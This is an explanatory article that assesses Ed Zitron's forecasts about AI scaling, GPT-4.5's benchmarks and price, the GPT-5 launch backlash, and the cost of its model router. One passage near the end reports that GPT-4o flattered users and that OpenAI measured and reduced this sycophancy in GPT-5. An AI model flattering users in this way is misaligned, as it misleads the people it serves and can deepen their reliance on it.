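# Ed Zitron on GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and diminishing returns from AI scaling

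## What did Zitron predict before the 2025 launches?

Ed Zitron is a writer and podcaster who argues that generative AI, software that produces text, images and code on request, costs far too much and has little room left to improve. He runs a public relations firm, EZPR, hosts the weekly podcast *Better Offline* and writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*. The newsletter had passed 80,000 subscribers by the time of a *Wired* profile quoted in Tsai's *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (2026). He earns part of his income by publicising AI companies, a tension that Longreads (2025) thought he rarely discusses.

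During 2024, Zitron predicted that the next big models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would disappoint. His main reason was that adding data and computing power was improving the models less and less. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. People who argue about those launches often treat four claims as one: that the launches disappointed, that larger training runs bring smaller gains, that the models would stop improving, and that the business is unprofitable. Zitron has held all four, but none of them implies the rest.

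### How developers build a language model

A large language model continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 1.4 tokens per English word, so a token averages a little under three quarters of a word.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in a vast collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the right token more likely. Part of post-training, which comes afterwards, uses human ratings to make answers more helpful. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

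That kind of reinforcement learning led to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of its first, o1, in September 2024. Reasoning models use much more computing power during inference (running a finished model to answer requests) because they generate many extra tokens.

### What the scaling law promised

Companies poured money into pretraining because its payoff looked predictable. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, a number for prediction error that falls as a model assigns higher probability to the token that really comes next. The loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data and computing power ("compute") grew. With the compute split well between a bigger model and more data, the curve was

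$$L \propto C^{-0.050}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ the compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. That is an 11% reduction.

Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3.00, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.67, or about 7%. A hundred times the compute lowers it to 2.38, or about 9%. If the original run used one unit of compute, the first improvement of 0.33 takes nine more units, and the next 0.29 takes another ninety. Halving the original loss would take about a million times the original compute.

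So the scaling law included diminishing returns from the start, in the sense that each added unit of compute removes less error. Kaplan and colleagues use the phrase in their discussion, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the same results that way, since each doubling of model size or of data lowers the loss by only a few percent. If the next model costs ten times more and predicts text slightly better, that is evidence that the law is holding.

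The scaling law doesn't measure how much a small fall in error is worth to a user. Kaplan and colleagues left that question open, and suggested that smooth progress in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They also pointed out that some of the loss can never go away, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The distance to that minimum may matter most, and a small drop could cover a good part of it. Zitron and the AI companies disagree mainly about whether the next tenfold increase will produce a model that can do something new, and people who accept the same curve can disagree about that.

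The curve above assumes that the dataset grows along with the model. If the dataset stays fixed, the loss in the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted approaches a limit that no increase in model size can beat. A shortage of text would therefore make returns to compute worse than the ordinary curve implies. There is also no deeper theory that guarantees the curve, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for its shape as unclear.

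### The forecasts of 2024

Zitron made his first forecast of 2024 with a deadline in *Have We Reached Peak AI?*, which The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* dates to 18 March 2024. Much of the essay is framed as "what if" questions, but its conclusions are firm. Zitron wrote that AI could do "not that much, and not much more in the future". He also wrote that hallucinations, which are confidently worded false statements, "are not going away", because a model generates a best guess from its training data and has no knowledge to check it against. He gave the industry three quarters to prove itself, until around the end of 2024.

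In April, Zitron added an argument about data in *Bubble Trouble*. He drew on a *Wall Street Journal* article in which the researcher Pablo Villalobos estimated that GPT-5 would need at least five times the training data of GPT-4. Villalobos also said that only a tenth of the most widely used web collection was good enough to use. The obvious substitute was synthetic data, which is text generated by models. Zitron thought this a terrible idea and cited a 2023 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues on "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rarer features of the original data. He still concluded only that demand for AI might collapse if the next generation of models failed to make a significant leap.

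By July, Zitron doubted the technology itself. In *Pop Culture*, he wrote that it was easy to see how generative AI would get better, but far harder, "if not impossible", to see how it would lead anywhere beyond where it already was. Later that month, in *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, he attributed the limit to the transformer, the neural-network design that underlies GPT and its rivals. He saw no signs that it could do "significantly more than it currently does". He accepted that future versions might be faster and more accurate, but did not count that as doing more. He introduced the essay by saying that he was "neither an engineer nor an economist" and had no inside information.

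In the same essay, Zitron responded to a Reuters report that OpenAI was working on a technology called Strawberry that would bring "advanced reasoning capabilities". He wrote that this might need entirely new branches of psychology and mathematics and was "very, very unlikely" to happen, though he allowed that OpenAI might have research he did not know about. OpenAI released a preview of Strawberry, renamed o1, within two months. Whether o1 really reasons is debatable, but OpenAI had found a new way to improve its models, which Zitron had considered unlikely.

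Zitron made his first direct prediction about GPT-5 in August, writing in *Burst Damage* that it "likely wouldn't change the game enough to matter". He also wrote that it wasn't "super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by the deadline he had set in March. Instead of setting a new date, he wrote that the bubble would have popped once the big cloud companies publicly and significantly cut their spending on generative AI, or once OpenAI or its closest rival, Anthropic, collapsed or had to accept a rescue on bad terms.

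### What the press reported about Orion

Zitron had mostly been reasoning from outside the AI companies until November 2024, when reporters began to hear something similar from people inside them. Bloomberg reported, in an article NDTV republished in full, that OpenAI had finished the initial training of a model code-named Orion in September. Two people familiar with the matter said the model had missed OpenAI's performance goals. It did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data, partly because there was too little code to train on. The people said that OpenAI did not so far consider Orion as big an improvement as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5.

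Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was also falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus, which beat its predecessor by less than expected given its size and cost. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* summarises an earlier report by The Information, citing OpenAI employees, that Orion was not reliably better than its predecessor at certain tasks.

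These were anonymous accounts of unfinished products, and Orion was still going through months of post-training. Even so, three companies running into the same trouble at once is decent evidence that pretraining had become harder to profit from, though weaker evidence about why. The sources blamed a lack of good new data, which Zitron had been warning about since the spring, but they also complained about cost, and a model can improve exactly as the scaling curve predicts and still not justify its price. In a podcast quoted by NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended scaling laws fairly modestly, calling them "empirical regularities" that he would bet on continuing, though he wasn't certain they would.

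### The argument of *Godot Isn't Making it*

Zitron took the reports as vindication. In December 2024 he opened *Godot Isn't Making it* with a list of his forecasts from that year. In February he said generative AI had no killer apps, and in March that it had peaked. In April he warned about GPT-5 and data, in July he called the architecture a dead end, and in August he said GPT-5 would not matter.

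Zitron's argument assumes that developers can improve a model only with more data or more compute. He says he had long expected diminishing returns from both. He argues that the data is running out and that companies, which all train on much the same material, end up selling near-identical products at rising cost. The data shortage is the best-supported step in the argument. Bloomberg's sources described it, and the scaling law implies that a fixed stock of data limits what a larger model can achieve.

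Zitron also argues from the limits of the design. A transformer produces its output by probability, so it will sometimes assert things that are false, and this rules it out for the many business tasks that need high reliability. In one place he says hallucination "may never go away", at least with current technology, and in another he calls it a "totally unfixable problem". The weaker claim is plausible, but it doesn't establish a ceiling on usefulness, because developers can catch errors without stopping the model from making them. The programmer Dan Luu makes this objection in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), a hostile review of Zitron's forecasts. Luu had noted in 2024 that AI-written code became halfway decent if one ran the model in a loop until the code compiled and passed its tests.

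The third step of Zitron's argument does not depend on the first two. Borrowing a point from the economist Daron Acemoglu, he argues that "more powerful" models do not unlock new features or change what anyone can build with them. He says a slightly better white elephant is still a white elephant. He dismisses benchmark scores as increasingly easy to game and describes the industry's products as "trapped in amber for over a year". He bases his answer to the question that Kaplan and colleagues had left open on the products then on sale. The question was reasonable in 2024, when ChatGPT was the only AI product that most people could name. But his argument is weak when applied to future models, because he gives no reason why new abilities would not appear later, apart from the limits covered in the earlier steps.

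Zitron predicts that Orion "will underwhelm, as will its competitors' models", and that the technology "won't do much more than it can do now". He also predicts that one of the giant cloud companies will eventually back down and cut its spending, and that the AI era will then be over.

### The reply about reasoning models

Zitron reports that defenders of the industry already had an answer. The Information had suggested that a disappointing Orion might not matter much, because OpenAI could combine it with o1. The technology journalist Casey Newton thought slower gains from training would do less damage than people assumed, relying partly on Anthropic's view that scaling was not ending.

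The o1 approach directly challenges Zitron's first premise. If reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at inference also improve a model, then more data and pretraining compute are not the only ways to improve it, and a slowdown in pretraining is weak evidence of where abilities will stop. The shortage of text also matters less, because training on checkable problems doesn't require more human writing. Luu similarly recalls that within minutes of learning how such training works, he could think of several ways to generate more synthetic data.

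Zitron answers mostly with scorn. He writes that OpenAI's only remaining choice is to start "stapling its reasoning model onto its main Large Language Model", and that nobody at the company or in the press can describe the wonderful result that is supposed to follow. He objects to Newton that Anthropic is hardly a reliable source, given Amodei's prediction that AI would help to cure most mental illness. He expects agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with other software, to cost more than most businesses can afford, and he notes that Anthropic itself called its own demonstration slow and prone to mistakes. He has a point about the vagueness, and the cost of long inference was a serious open question at the time. But his forecast depended on the new kind of training failing to make models more capable, and he never argues that it would fail.

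### Which of the forecasts can be checked

Zitron's prediction that Orion would underwhelm can be checked against the benchmark Bloomberg's sources gave, the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It is less clear which model the prediction covers, because Zitron treated Orion and GPT-5 as the same model, whereas OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 and gave the name GPT-5 to a later system. Luu first scored one of the forecasts against GPT-5, switched to GPT-4.5 after a reader objected, and still found Zitron's wording unclear.

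The forecast that models would stop gaining abilities is bolder than the Orion forecast and easier to test. It is wrong if later models reliably do useful things that the models of December 2024 could not. It could be wrong even if the Orion forecast is right, because a weak model from pretraining and a strong one from reinforcement learning could easily come out in the same year.

Many of Zitron's other predictions can't be tested. His prediction that a cloud company will back down "at some point" has no deadline, and nothing that happens by any given date could disprove his claim that hallucination may never go away entirely. Luu observes that after August 2024, when Zitron gave up on deadlines, dated forecasts became rarer and open-ended ones more common. Even the July warning about OpenAI's survival was hard to get wrong. Zitron wrote that the company would have to raise more money than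 any startup in history or find some extraordinary breakthrough, and that he was not saying it would "for sure collapse".

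## What did he say about GPT-4.5, and did it show that scaling had stalled?

Zitron had forecast that OpenAI's Orion model would underwhelm, and the first test of that forecast came on 27 February 2025, when OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. The company offered a "research preview" to developers and to people paying $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, and promised to extend it to cheaper subscriptions later. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described it as OpenAI's "largest and best model for chat yet". GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and OpenAI had scaled up its pretraining, so outsiders could now check fairly directly whether more data and compute still brought worthwhile gains.

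### The price and the pitch

Developers paid $75 per million input tokens (the text they sent to the model) and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT, cost $2.50 and $10, so GPT-4.5 was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output. Even o1 cost less, at $15 and $60. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes using GPT-4.5 to summarise a long online discussion. The summary took 154 seconds and cost $2.11. At GPT-4o's prices, the same number of tokens would have cost about 8 cents.

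When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the model, he said it was the first that felt to him "like talking to a thoughtful person". The bad news, he said, was that it was "a giant, expensive model" and that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", the chips it needed to run it. He warned that the model wouldn't "crush benchmarks" but said it had "a magic to it" that he hadn't felt before.

OpenAI's documents were not entirely consistent about what the extra compute had achieved. In the announcement, the company wrote that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities". In the system card, a safety report published the same day, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and brought no new frontier capabilities compared with the company's reasoning models. OpenAI deleted the "frontier" line within hours, Kahn reported in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI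 launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025).

Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, but it never showed the across-the-board jump in ability that the name implied. OpenAI's staff explained the numbering differently in a recorded talk about training GPT-4.5, which Glenn Lockwood, who writes about large-scale computing, quotes at length. They said each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase. They described GPT-4.5 as a tenfold step, which is half of a hundredfold on a logarithmic scale and so matches the name. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have hoped that a tenfold step would be enough to produce a model worth calling GPT-5.

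### What Zitron said

In his *Monologue* podcast episode of 7 March 2025, subtitled *OpenAI Is Getting Desperate*, Zitron begins by asking what GPT-4.5 does differently from GPT-4o or its rivals. He answers "I have absolutely no idea", and he thinks Altman doesn't know either. He contrasts the talk of magic around GPT-4.5 with the launch of GPT-4o, when Altman could list concrete selling points: it was fast, handled audio and images, was good at coding and was available to free users.

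He calls GPT-4.5's price incredible for such a vague improvement. He also guesses that a token is "maybe three words". It is less than one, so his mistake makes the model look about four times cheaper per word than it was.

Most of the rest concerns OpenAI's pricing plans. Altman had floated turning the $20 subscription into credits that customers could spend on any product, with the option of buying more. Zitron sees this as a way "to raise prices without actually raising them", though he admits this is all theoretical. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI executives had told investors about future agents costing $2,000 a month for well-paid office workers, $10,000 for software development and $20,000 for "PhD-level" research. Nobody could tell him what these agents would do. He concludes that OpenAI is "a desperate company run by a desperate man".

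The complaint about vagueness is fair, because OpenAI was asking a very high price and couldn't clearly explain what customers would get for it. The charge of desperation is harder to support. A company losing money might well raise its prices, but so might one without enough chips to meet demand, and Altman had just said that OpenAI was short of chips.

Zitron makes no technical argument about scaling in the monologue. He doesn't discuss how much compute went into GPT-4.5 or how much improvement that compute should have produced. Listeners who take the episode as evidence of diminishing returns have to connect it to his 2024 forecasts themselves.

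He comes closer to making that link in *Power Cut*, a newsletter from early March, where he writes that GPT-4.5 offers "modest-at-best improvements" at a ruinous price and does worse than competing models on several benchmarks. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, he adds that a six-month training run cost around $500 million and that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to produce a model good enough to justify the expense. This is in effect a claim about diminishing returns to money, though he doesn't use those terms or compare the result with earlier generations.

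*Power Cut* is mainly about Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. According to the investment bank TD Cowen, Microsoft had walked away from more than a gigawatt of planned data-centre capacity. Zitron asks why it would do this just as OpenAI released its most demanding model. He reasons that Microsoft can see what OpenAI has coming, and suggests that it may expect GPT-4.5 to flop or may doubt the future of generative AI altogether. But the same TD Cowen report described rising demand from Oracle for Stargate, OpenAI's own data-centre project. Zitron concedes that OpenAI might just be moving its computing elsewhere, in which case Microsoft's retreat is weak evidence about the models.

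By April, when Zitron published *OpenAI Is a Systemic Risk to the Tech Industry*, he was using GPT-4.5 mainly as an example of OpenAI's "obscene costs" and its shortage of chips. Luu writes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that Zitron repeatedly claimed in 2024 and 2025 that, for fundamental reasons, language models couldn't improve further. Zitron's pieces on GPT-4.5 fit that belief, but he doesn't argue for it in them.

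### What the benchmarks showed

OpenAI published scores that allow a better test. The first two rows below come from SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. GPQA tests science, AIME is a mathematics competition, and the last two tests measure programming. A dash means OpenAI gave no figure in its announcement. The small reasoning model o3-mini was run at its highest effort setting in the last four rows.

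| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct | 62.5% | 38.2% | 47% | 15% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 37.1% | 61.8% | 44% | 80.3% |
| GPQA | 71.4% | 53.6% | – | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 9.3% | – | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.0% | 30.7% | – | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | 32.6% | 23.3% | – | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table. It made 38% fewer errors on GPQA and solved almost four times as many AIME problems. "Modest-at-best" describes those gains poorly, though it fits some of the others. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's only 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the type of question, where 50% would mean no preference.

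GPT-4.5 compares much less favorably with o3-mini, a reasoning model that was far better at mathematics and SWE-bench. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, Chow and Gross-Whitaker put o3-mini's price at a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5 had a large lead on factual questions, as one would expect from a bigger model with more pretraining, since step-by-step reasoning can correct a calculation but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

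OpenAI left o1 out of most of these comparisons, but it reported in the system card that GPT-4.5 scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of its tests for dangerous capabilities. METR, an organisation that measures how well models work on their own, estimated that an early version of GPT-4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 minutes. That version scored between GPT-4o and o1 on METR's tests.

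The SimpleQA figures are also relevant to Zitron's claim that hallucinations are not going away. GPT-4.5's correct and hallucinated answers add up to 99.6%, so it hardly ever declined to answer. It hallucinated less than GPT-4o because it got more answers right, but it was no better at declining questions it couldn't answer. More pretraining had reduced hallucinations but not the guessing that Zitron had identified as their cause.

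### Had pretraining reached a limit?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought GPT-4.5 showed that scaling had stalled. In *Hot take*, he called the model "mostly a nothing burger" and took it as proof that pure scaling would "hit a wall, or at least reach a point of massively diminishing returns", which are very different outcomes. His evidence was that the model still hallucinated, still made stupid mistakes and barely beat the latest Claude on some measures. This shows that scaling hadn't solved the known problems, but a model can keep its old faults and still improve at the usual rate.

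Zitron and others also repeated a developer's comment to *Ars Technica* that GPT-4.5 was "a lemon". Zitron himself reports that the developer was comparing its performance with its price. The price mostly reflects what a very large model costs to run, and is weak evidence of how much GPT-4.5 gained from training.

The machine-learning writer Andriy Burkov, whom Willison quoted that April, made the stronger claim that GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 had shown that greater size "no longer provides benefits" without reinforcement learning for reasoning. The table contradicts that claim if it is read literally, because GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o without any such training.

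One sign of a real limit would be that prediction error, or loss, had stopped falling as the scaling law implied. OpenAI's staff said in their talk that it still fell predictably. Lockwood nevertheless calls GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", on the grounds that nobody cared about the model and that Altman then stopped promising imminent superintelligence. That is evidence about people's mood, but the scaling law predicts only that ten times the compute will lower the loss a little.

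The same talk supports Zitron's warnings about a shortage of data. The staff said that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 onwards they were, in some respects, "much more data bound". They expected to overcome this through a series of small improvements in how efficiently models learn from data, and saw no reason to predict that scaling would stall. Because they had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, their admission about data is more credible than their forecast.

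Prediction error could also keep falling without making the models more capable. When GPT-4.5 came out, the researcher Jaime Sevilla compared its performance with the trend in earlier models. Those models had gained roughly 10 percentage points on GPQA for each tenfold increase in training compute, and GPT-4.5 scored almost 18 points higher than GPT-4o. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4o and post-training also affects the scores, but it doesn't suggest that the gains had stopped.

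Both sides most often quote Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who tried the model before its release. Karpathy said that GPT-4.5 had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and that everything about it was "a little bit better", though not in ways that were "trivial to point to". Zitron quotes those words in both the monologue and *Power Cut*, and paraphrases them as "it's a little bit better, but I can't really tell you why". He leaves out Karpathy's recollection, just before those words, of a hackathon two years earlier where people had also struggled to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. Karpathy said GPT-4.5 made him feel that he was back at that hackathon.

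In context, Karpathy was describing a step that felt much like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was the jump Orion was supposed to match. He remembered that earlier step as subtle, but Chow and Gross-Whitaker write that GPT-4 "blew past GPT-3.5". Karpathy also ran an informal poll in which people compared answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won four of the five rounds.

GPT-4.5 disappointed users partly because they compared it with GPT-4o, which already included later improvements in training. The tenfold increase in compute was relative to the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the difference from that model would have been much easier to see. But that comparison would not isolate the effect of the extra pretraining either, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of better methods.

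Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gave the explanation that best fits the scores. He argued at the launch that if o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems, pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025. Reasoning still offered easy gains, and he thought pretraining could wait until those became harder to find. *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode from June 2025, presents McGrew as expecting a year defined by reasoning while pretraining "hits diminishing returns". That view of pretraining is close to Zitron's, but McGrew was comparing two ways of using the same compute, and thought one of them was producing large gains. OpenAI similarly expected that a model like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger base for later reasoning training.

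### What became of the model

OpenAI had warned on launch day that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in its API, the paid interface for developers, because the model used so much compute. About a month and a half later, as Chow and Gross-Whitaker recount, it announced that it would retire the model. It later removed GPT-4.5 from the model menu on ChatGPT's website, as Gwern notes in *‘GPT-4.5’ directory*.

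In his monologue, Zitron mocked Altman's story that users were emailing to beg OpenAI never to withdraw GPT-4.5, and asked whether the company had "ever even taken away a model". The announcement came within six weeks. It supports his view that the model cost too much for what it offered. It is much weaker evidence that scaling had stalled, because a company short of chips has good reason to drop its most expensive model even if the training went exactly as predicted.

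## What did he say about GPT-5, and what went wrong with its launch?

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and most of the other models that ChatGPT users could choose from. Many users were furious, and within five days OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying customers and loosened its new usage limits. Zitron responded that month with two newsletters and a podcast monologue. He argued that OpenAI had made ChatGPT worse to save money, that users couldn't say what they liked about ChatGPT, and that the new system might cost more to run than the old one.

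### The launch and the retreat

Altman had helped set very high expectations. Zitron recalls that Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that GPT-5 had scared him. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) adds that the model arrived much later than OpenAI had promised, and that the company's leaders kept making grander claims about AI in the meantime. KnowTechie reported that a bar chart in the live presentation showed a lower score with a taller bar.

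In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them for each message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* presents the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3. According to Goldman's *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025), Altman wanted to replace the old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess".

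The router broke on the first day. Altman said in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that it was down for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. The quality of answers varied even when the router worked. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor quoted by Willison (2025), complained that users sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within one conversation.

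Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the loss of GPT-4o caused the most anger on ChatGPT's Reddit forum. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose working routines had broken and others who were grieving. One user, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, accused OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" and said GPT-4o had helped them through depression.

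OpenAI retreated quickly. On 8 August, Altman said that people on the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that by 12 August GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users, and users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5. Plus subscribers could send the reasoning model 3,000 messages a week, up from 200 at launch. Only subscribers to the $200 Pro plan could use GPT-4.5, "due to GPUs". On 15 August, OpenAI made GPT-5's tone warmer because users had found it too reserved.

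Altman admitted that withdrawing models so suddenly when people relied on them had been a mistake. He also promised "plenty of notice" if GPT-4o ever left again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving 15 days' notice.

Most of this anger was about OpenAI's product decisions. People who had built their work or their emotional lives around GPT-4o would probably have objected to losing it overnight even if GPT-5 had been far more capable. The backlash shows that the launch went badly, but it is poor evidence about whether scaling had stalled.

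### Did OpenAI remove choice to save money?

Zitron published *The Enshittification of Generative AI* the day after GPT-5 launched. The writer Cory Doctorow coined "enshittification" for the way online platforms get worse as their owners try to extract more from the people who depend on them. In Zitron's version, a company spends heavily on an almost unlimited product, then degrades it and moves features into more expensive subscriptions.

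He thought GPT-5 fitted this pattern closely. ChatGPT Plus subscribers went from six models to two, while OpenAI kept more choice for its most expensive plans. People who had been able to send hundreds of messages a day to the small o4-mini reasoning models now had 200 reasoning messages a week. OpenAI said the router would choose the best model for the job, but Zitron suspected it would send people to the cheapest one whenever it could. He called GPT-5 a "trust me bro" product because users had no way to check.

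OpenAI had a motive, since it was short of chips and had hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing. Many people shared the suspicion, including some of the users described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*. But OpenAI raised the weekly limit, Zitron's best evidence, fifteenfold after only five days. The company called the increase temporary, so he had reason to expect a reversal.

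Later changes only partly support Zitron. OpenAI began testing advertisements on its Free plan and its low-cost Go plan in February 2026, which fits the idea of extracting more from users once they depend on a product. But by November 2026, users on those plans had unlimited everyday text chats, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was steadily rationing what it used to give away.

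Zitron was also suspicious of "priority processing", a faster service that OpenAI had begun offering to all developers at nearly double the usual API price. He believed the only reason to offer it was that OpenAI planned to make ordinary access worse or would have to. That could happen, but charging extra for speed is also a normal way to share out scarce capacity, and he had no evidence that the ordinary service had deteriorated.

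### Was the attachment to GPT-4o only a matter of feel?

In March, Zitron mocked Altman's report that users were begging OpenAI never to withdraw GPT-4.5. In *The Agony of GPT-5*, his 15 August monologue, he quoted a user who had called that model their only friend. He now called such attachment "actually genuinely sad" and said he wasn't sure he even wanted to make fun of it.

Zitron thought users had grown attached to GPT-4o because they had never been told what ChatGPT was for. Bosses and the media had pushed them to use AI, so they opened ChatGPT and invented their own reasons for liking it. He compared them to players of live-service games, which are online games that their makers keep changing. These players invest so much time that any change feels like a betrayal. He noted that after GPT-4o returned, some users insisted it was a different model under the old name, while others in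 the same discussions said it was exactly the same. He thought something like a placebo effect explained the whole attachment.

Zitron's account of the paranoia is good, but he goes too far when he says that users couldn't tell anyone why GPT-4o was different except that it felt more human. GPT-5 did behave differently, because OpenAI had trained it to flatter people less. The company reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to provoke them, and warned that such changes can make users less satisfied. Zitron suspected that GPT-4o's sycophancy had won people over. A user who says the new model feels colder may be describing that change accurately without knowing its cause.

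He also called GPT-5 "much more of the same" and said it had no really new or interesting capabilities. He based this on his distrust of benchmarks and on what users were saying, and ran no comparison of his own. He also had little evidence that the vast majority of users disliked the model. Reddit posts come from the people who care most, so they don't show what most of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users thought.

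### The claim that GPT-5 cost more to run

Zitron made his most technical argument in mid-August in *How Does GPT-5 Work?*, which relied on one unnamed source at a computing infrastructure company. He wrote that ChatGPT with GPT-5 was "potentially more expensive to run" than before and could at times use more than twice as many tokens per query.

His explanation concerns the hidden instructions ChatGPT adds to every conversation, which tell the model, for example, that it is a helpful chatbot. Earlier versions put these instructions before the user's message. But the router has to read the message before it can choose a model, and each model has its own instructions. Zitron said this forced OpenAI to reverse the order, so it could no longer use prompt caching for the instructions and had to process them again with every message.

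A language model does a large calculation on each token it reads and needs the results while writing its answer. Prompt caching saves the results for the opening text of a request and reuses them in later requests that begin the same way. OpenAI explains in its developer guide that everything up to the end of the saved text must match exactly. If the user's message comes first, the requests differ from the first word, and nothing after that can be reused. Zitron was therefore right that putting the user's message first would be expensive.

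To illustrate the size of the loss, suppose the hidden instructions are 2,000 tokens long and a user sends ten messages of 100 tokens each. An ordinary input token costs one unit, a token saved for reuse costs 1.25 units when it is first saved, and each later use of it costs 0.1 units. These ratios match OpenAI's developer prices for most of its models since GPT-5.6, but they are only a rough guide to what ChatGPT cost the company in 2025. The example leaves out the replies and the growing conversation history.

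| Arrangement | Cost of ten messages |
|---|---|
| Instructions first, then the message | 5,300 units |
| Message first, then the instructions | 21,000 units |
| A router reads the message, then the chosen model gets the instructions first | 6,300 units |

If the instructions come first, the system uses 2,500 units to save them once, 1,800 to reuse them nine times and 1,000 to read the messages, for a total of 5,300. If the message comes first, the system processes all 2,100 tokens at the full rate every time, which uses about four times as many units.

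The last row shows the weakness in Zitron's explanation. A router can read the message in a separate step, choose a model, and then send that model a new request that starts with its instructions. The example adds 1,000 units for the router to read every message at full price. If the router needed more text than that, its own fixed instructions could also come first and be reused. OpenAI may still have built the system in the wasteful way Zitron's source described, but a router doesn't require that design.

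When the router changes models during a conversation, the new model can't use the results saved from the old model's internal calculations, so it must read the whole conversation again. With 10,000 tokens of history, the history adds 1,000 units to the cost of the next message if the same model answers, and 12,500 if a new model has to read and save everything. But the new model's fixed instructions may already be saved from other people's conversations, and if the router soon returns to the first model, that model's saved results may still be available.

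This loss happens only when the model changes. Zitron makes the stronger claim that every message adds overhead, whichever model the user selects. That claim depends entirely on his source being right about the order of the text.

Lost caching also doesn't explain the claimed doubling of tokens. Caching reduces the work the computer must repeat, but the prompt contains the same number of tokens either way. More likely, the router was sending more messages to the reasoning model, which writes many extra tokens before it answers. Zitron noticed this when a four-word question made ChatGPT "think longer" for no apparent reason.

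### Did the router save money?

Zitron was partly replying to an article from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) argued in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* that the router would lower costs by sending easy questions to small "mini" models. A question such as why the sky is blue might then cost little more to answer than a web search. OpenAI could save its computing power for valuable questions, such as how to find a lawyer, and eventually earn a fee when someone bought something.

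Latent Space's *GPT-5's Router* similarly argues that routing can get more capability per dollar. That is sound, because using an expensive model where a cheap one would do is wasteful. But Doug and colleagues seem to have misread one detail. OpenAI said at launch that the router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model, and that the mini models took over once people reached their usage limits. Zitron was right to doubt that their article described GPT-5 as it then worked.

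The same article contains the best evidence for his conclusion about cost. Doug and colleagues report that the number of users who got a reasoning model rose sevenfold among free users on the first day, and nearly three and a half times among paying users. Over 99% of free users had never used one before. The new users of reasoning models were getting answers that took more computing power, even if the router saved money elsewhere.

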